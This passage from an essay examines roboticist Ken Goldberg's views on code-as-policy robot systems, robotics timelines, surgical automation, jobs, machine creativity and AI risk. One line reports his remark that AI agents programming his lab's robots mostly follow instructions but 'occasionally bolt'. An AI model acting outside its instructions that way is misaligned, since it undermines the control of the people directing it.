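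The comparison with vision-language-action models is less impressive than it sounds. On 30 tasks from a standard test, Fu and colleagues changed either the positions of the objects or the instruction. With new instructions, CaP-Agent0 succeeded 14% to 18% of the time, and the best of three vision-language-action models at most 1%. With new positions, CaP-Agent0 succeeded 12% to 26% of the time, and the best model 17% to 38%. Code coped better with new instructions, but neither approach was close to reliable. Grasping was again the bottleneck in tests that the developers of a competing system ran for *MobiAgent* (2026), where CaP-X reached a radio in all ten trials but grasped it in only two.

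In July 2026 Goldberg's lab, with Nvidia and Bosch, published a more structured version, *GaP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026). Several language-model agents connect ready-made skills into a graph, a kind of flowchart for the robot. Other agents rehearse it in simulation and fix what fails. The robot then runs the finished graph without the agents, although some skills can still call a model that interprets images and text. The system is for jobs in which the workspace stays the same but the objects vary, like the sorting that Ambi's machines do.

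| Task | Where | Success of GaP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a requested grocery item in a basket | Real robot | 25 of 25 | 8 of 25, by an automatic planning system |
| Packing groceries | Real robot | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30, by the same system |
| Making popcorn on a stove | Real robot | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20, by the same system |
| Plugging in USB-C cables | Real robot | 121 of 130 | – |
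| Moving crates to a washing machine | Simulation | 143 of 150 | 148 of 150, by an expert's program |

In the popcorn task, the first graph worked only 33% of the time in simulation. During rehearsal, the agents found that the gripper was missing the pan, so they had the system look for the handle and adjusted where the pan should go. These changes raised the rate to 94%.

Chen and colleagues also combined the two approaches. MolmoAct2, a vision-language-action model, succeeded 97% of the time when the groceries were in their usual places, but only 20% when their positions varied in several ways at once. When GaP first moved the camera above the right object and then handed over to MolmoAct2, the rate rose to 66%. GaP alone reached 97%, though it had the advantage of starting with information about the objects' shapes and the workspace layout.

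GaP is also slow, taking an average of 67 seconds to pick up and place an item, while Chen and colleagues give the industry standard as about seven seconds. They say it also isn't reliable enough for industry yet, and that soft objects and moving targets need more work. Another group adapted GaP to a mobile robot for *TAMPAgent* (2026), without the rehearsals or the skill library. In the runs they inspected, the agent built one generic graph and ran it again for every action, up to 179 times, so most of the planning happened outside the graph.

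In *I changed my mind about world models*, Lorica (2026) says that with code as policy, AI builds the robot system instead of controlling it. Code as policy doesn't provide the missing data about shoelaces or buttons. But it could lower the cost of setting up robots for ordinary commercial jobs, and more of those robots would then be collecting data.

### His forecasts

| Date | Where | What he expected |
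|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 80,000 Hours | The missing breakthroughs might take 10, 20 or 30 years |
| Spring 2025 (published in November) | A3 | He would bet against capable humanoids within two years, and was not sure about five or even ten |
| August 2025 | Goldberg's editorial | General-purpose robots will be common one day, and he hopes to live to see it |
| December 2025 | The Investor's Podcast | Robots will pick things up off the floor and put them away within a decade, but science-fiction robots will take longer |
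| June 2026 | Leiphone | It will happen, but he doesn't know when |

Goldberg bases these dates more on his experience of how long hard problems take than on the 100,000-year figure, which doesn't imply any of them. He compares robotics with nuclear fusion and curing cancer, which have both taken far longer than people had hoped. The dates are hard to check because he doesn't say what a humanoid would have to do, or how reliably, for him to lose the bet. Tedrake, who argued for data in the 2025 debate, said afterwards that solving robotics "may take decades", so people who disagree with Goldberg about the method don't necessarily expect faster results.

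Goldberg consistently says that general-purpose robots will come. He told A3 that he was certain of it, and told 80,000 Hours that he would be happy if they came sooner than he expected.

He worries about what will happen if people expect general-purpose robots too soon. On 80,000 Hours he described the usual cycle, in which expectations rise, the technology disappoints, and people decide that all of it was hype. Funding then dries up for years, in what researchers call a winter. His example was the internet bubble, which burst around 2000, though the internet later became very important. By December 2025 he was also worried that if humanoids disappoint investors, the backlash could hurt companies like his own, Ambi, whose robots already do useful work.

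## Does he expect machines to replace people?

Goldberg expects machines to take over many tasks but not most jobs. In September 2026 he told Scallan that robots won't steal jobs but will "shift" them, which is close to what he has said since 2015. His reasons have changed more, since he no longer thinks creativity is beyond machines.

### Multiplicity and the singularity

Goldberg set out the idea of multiplicity in a short essay on the question of the World Economic Forum's Davos debate, *Will machines make better decisions than humans?* (2015). He answered that the best decisions will come from diverse groups of people working with diverse groups of machines. He gave Robohub the examples of Google's search engine, Wikipedia and Google's self-driving car. In his essay *Multiplicity has More Potential Than Singularity*, he explains that search needs many algorithms and many people, who write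 and link the web pages and show which results are useful by clicking on them. IEEE RAS quotes a more physical example from WIRED's 2018 article, in which a robot hands somebody a screwdriver.

Goldberg thinks talk of the singularity does harm. He told Robohub that it was sensational and scared people. In a later essay, *Multiplicity*, he added that it discourages workers, and that a more important question is how people can work with machines in new ways. *Countering singularity sensationalism* (Siegel, 2015) reprints the start of a book review Goldberg wrote for *Nature*, in which he compared the fear of the singularity to the racist panic over Chinese immigrants in nineteenth-century America. In 2026 he similarly told Scallan that people fear robots as they fear foreigners coming for their jobs, and that they exaggerate what robots can do. None of these objections shows whether machines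 will surpass people.

Goldberg's idea of multiplicity combines a claim about the present, that people and machines already work together, with a prediction that machines won't surpass people, though he tends to present the two as a single idea. The first claim is plainly true, but it offers workers little protection. Somebody who marks an email as spam helps train the filter, which Goldberg counts as multiplicity, but nobody gets paid for it.

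He also supports multiplicity with a result from machine learning. A random forest is a group of decision trees, simple programs that each sort things using a series of tests and then vote on the answer. Goldberg says Leo Breiman and Adele Cutler of Berkeley proved that such a group will always beat a single tree on complex problems with noisy data, provided the trees are diverse enough. For example, if three programs are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time.

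This result holds even if none of the voters is human. It also fails when one voter is much better than the others. Suppose a machine is right 95% of the time and two people are each right 70% of the time, again independently. A majority vote of the three is right only 89% of the time, so it would be best to ignore the people's votes. People would still be useful if they could tell which cases the machine was likely to get wrong, but whether they can depends on the task. So the mathematics of diverse groups doesn't show that people will always be useful in them.

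Goldberg gave a separate argument for his prediction in Nautilus' *Robots Can't Dance* (2015). The futurist Ray Kurzweil had projected that computers would reach superhuman intelligence as their processing power grew. Goldberg called this a fallacy, arguing that more speed doesn't make a system smarter without new algorithms. He was partly right, since language models did need the transformer. But they also needed enormous amounts of text, and in 2024 he told 80,000 Hours that the big surprise was that the internet held enough of it. In the same interview he argued that technologies almost never improve exponentially, with computer chips as the rare exception.

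### Surgeons and their puppets

People sometimes tell Goldberg after a talk that a robot took out their nephew's appendix. He answers that a surgeon did it, using a robot as a tool. On The Investor's Podcast he called today's surgical robot a very useful and expensive "puppet", because the surgeon controls all its movements.

Goldberg wants surgical robots to perform parts of an operation themselves, such as suturing, while a surgeon supervises. He calls this augmented dexterity. He chose suturing because surgeons differ so much in how well they do it. His father-in-law, a surgeon, said he could look at a scar and know which colleague had operated. Uniform stitches spread the force evenly across the wound, so it heals faster and scars less.

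For each stitch, the robot must find a thin, shiny, curved needle and push it through the skin at the right point. A second gripper then grasps the tip, pulls the needle through with the right tension and hands it back. The thread is even harder to see than the needle and keeps getting in the way. Goldberg's group used ultraviolet light, among other techniques, to train a robot to see needles, and the robot then passed one between its two grippers 50 times in a row. In 2024 he told 80,000 Hours that the robot had made six stitches in a row with no human help, a result his group had presented the day before. He said it was not yet ready for use on people, but he expected augmented dexterity to arrive within a decade.

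Progress was slow. Goldberg reported in his Davos essay that surgical robots could learn repetitive parts of an operation from surgeons' examples, but getting to six stitches took about another ten years.

Goldberg expects patients to need surgeons for at least another 30 to 40 years, because surgery has such low fault tolerance and bleeding from a cut vessel can hide everything from view. He compared augmented dexterity to self-driving cars, and said nobody was proposing a "fully self-driving surgeon" who would be off playing golf. Robotaxis have since shown that low fault tolerance can delay full automation without preventing it, although surgery is much harder than driving. His forecast doesn't cover how many surgeons hospitals will need. If one surgeon could supervise several robots, hospitals might employ fewer surgeons even if every operation still had one.

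### Do warehouse workers get raises?

Goldberg's other main example is Ambi. He told 80,000 Hours that its machines do the job nobody wants, reaching into a deep bin and lifting out heavy things, while the workers look after the machines. On A3's podcast he said this turns workers into supervisors, and that they get raises because they are more productive.

This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a co-founder of the company that sells the machines. He gave no wage figures in either interview, and he didn't name a warehouse where it had happened or say how many people worked there before and after the robots arrived. He did acknowledge to 80,000 Hours that the machines eliminate some jobs.

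His account of Ambi's customers also makes the claim less convincing. On The Investor's Podcast he said that companies don't care about new AI and want to know only how much money it will save them. Some of that saving presumably comes from needing fewer hours of work per package. If each worker handles twice as many packages, the warehouse needs twice as many packages to keep everyone employed. Growth in online shopping has made up for some of this, but Goldberg didn't say whether it had at Ambi's customers.

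Goldberg has better evidence that full automation is difficult. Elon Musk originally wanted robots to do everything in Tesla's car factories, and Tesla's engineers came to Goldberg's lab for help with a task they couldn't get a robot to do. Musk later admitted that he had been wrong and that humans were underrated. Goldberg says people still install the wiring and upholstery in cars everywhere in the world.

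### Jobs

Goldberg made his fullest recent case about jobs in the 2026 Nautilus interview *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*. He argues that the aging population will leave the United States short of workers, especially nurses and carers. By his figures, the country had six workers for every retired person 30 years ago and has three today. He also thinks that machines usually automate only part of a job. Software now transcribes a journalist's interviews, for example, which leaves more time for research and talking to people. He thinks manual trades such as plumbing, electrical work and car repair are safe for a very long time because they need dexterity that robots lack.

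His colleagues mostly agree with him about robots. At a conference in China, about 3,000 people attended a debate on whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050. About 80% voted no beforehand and 90% afterwards. Goldberg, who co-wrote an article about the debate, thinks one of the speakers, Andra Keay, changed people's minds by saying that US unemployment, still about 4%, had stayed roughly constant for a century despite cars, computers and the internet.

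However, a steady unemployment rate can hide a lot of disruption. It went above 20% in the Great Depression, and it doesn't count people who have given up looking for work or taken a worse job. Adaptation can also take a long time. Goldberg's own example in *Multiplicity* is the spread of high schools as machines took over farm work. About 10% of American students attended high school in 1910, and it took until 1950 to reach 80%.

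The conference vote was also only about humanoids. Much office work needs no dexterity, so the difficulty of buttoning a shirt doesn't protect the people who do that work. Nautilus cites a November 2025 study that found a 16% decline in certain entry-level jobs since ChatGPT came out, though the timing alone doesn't prove that AI was the cause. Goldberg accepted that AI had made it harder for computer science graduates to find work than five years earlier, but he expects them to adapt.

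Call center work needs no dexterity either. Goldberg told Nautilus that people want a human in anything involving customer service, and that he prefers to have a person take his coffee order. But a company may choose a cheaper chatbot even if its customers would rather talk to a person.

An aging population may prevent mass unemployment without protecting any particular job, since a shortage of nurses doesn't help a call center worker who can't easily become one. Goldberg is also less attached to human contact than his argument suggests. He told Scallan that no robot would ever understand a person's stress and that people would want other people for that kind of understanding. But he said that if he needed help getting dressed in old age, he would prefer a robot to a stranger. On A3's podcast, he said the robot could also keep him company and talk to him about his old photos and emails.

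Goldberg accepts that he could be wrong about the technology. Rodriguez asked him to imagine that in 10 or 20 years robots had caused real job losses. Goldberg said this might happen if robots learned to repeat anything they saw in a video, and that people would probably move into healthcare, teaching and childcare. If robots could do everything, he suggested, people could play music and write poetry, though they might go crazy with so much free time.

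### How he changed his mind about creativity

In 2015 Goldberg thought machines could produce ideas but couldn't recognize the good ones. In *Robots Can't Dance* he imagined a program that combined every pair of 10,000 existing films, which would give 100 million combinations. He said he could write the program on his laptop right away. A few of the combinations would be good, but somebody would have to find them. Another program could learn from past hits, but it would pick more of the same and miss anything really new. He also admitted that his view was partly sentimental, because he wanted people to keep creativity for themselves.

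In *Multiplicity*, which cites work from as late as January 2019, he still listed creativity among the skills that AI could not replicate. In 2024 he told Rodriguez that language models were "astoundingly good" at writing poems and stories, although he said they did this by combining things they had already seen.

Goldberg now gives the example of asking ChatGPT, in its early days, for a hundred uses for a guitar pick. He expected it to start repeating itself. One of its answers was a miniature sail for a toy boat. On The Investor's Podcast he called this a "genius idea" that he would not have thought of himself, and on A3's podcast he said he could not deny that it was creative. Image generators had also surprised him, and he said he had been wrong.

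The guitar pick doesn't quite meet Goldberg's own standard from 2015, though, because ChatGPT produced a hundred ideas but he was the one who noticed the sail. A project from his lab comes closer because the machine also chooses among its ideas. Given a word such as "giraffe" and a picture of some blocks, a vision-language model generates ten designs, compares them and picks the best. A simulator checks that the design won't fall over, and a robot builds it ten times while the system makes small improvements. The system doesn't always work.

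This change of mind weakens part of his argument about jobs. Goldberg told Rodriguez that journalists were safe because they come up with novel insights, and that the arts and humanities would be safe too. He also expects audiences to prefer work by people, and these jobs depend more on that preference if machines can have original ideas too.

### What he says about AI risk

Goldberg spoke most clearly about the dangers of AI in a 2020 interview with the Rotman School of Management. He called predictions that superintelligent machines would threaten humanity "exaggerated and counterproductive", and said the idea of them dominating people was science fiction. He thought AI was still very far from matching human intelligence in general, but he wanted people to think about ethics, fairness and how others might abuse the technology.

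The risks he describes in detail are more immediate. On A3's podcast he imagined a robot malfunctioning and hurting an old person who lives alone and can no longer speak up, which he called a nightmare. On The Investor's Podcast he worried about the privacy of people with robots at home. He told Scallan that the AI agents his lab uses to program robots are like wild horses, which mostly do what they are told but occasionally bolt. He was describing a practical problem rather than giving a general view about controlling advanced AI, and his lab handles it with prompts and constraints.

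He has said even less about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would help build better AI systems, which would do the same even faster. Rodriguez says in her introduction that he doesn't put much weight on it, but that they spent their time on robotics and didn't debate it, so the interview doesn't include his reasons. His arguments about hands can't substitute for those reasons, because AI research consists largely of writing programs and running experiments on computers, and Goldberg says that language models are very good at programming.

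On A3's podcast, he said that his lab uses AI to generate research ideas, and that he hopes it will come up with new chip designs, which is one way AI could help build better AI.

AI can do a lot of the work without speeding research up very much. If it did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about a third faster. If it did nine tenths, research would go ten times as fast. The speedup therefore depends on how much of the work still needs people, which Goldberg doesn't discuss in these interviews.

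Robots' limitations could still slow an intelligence explosion, because somebody has to build the chip factories and power stations that more AI would need. But Goldberg's lab now has language models write its robots' programs, so better software could also help robots with the physical work.
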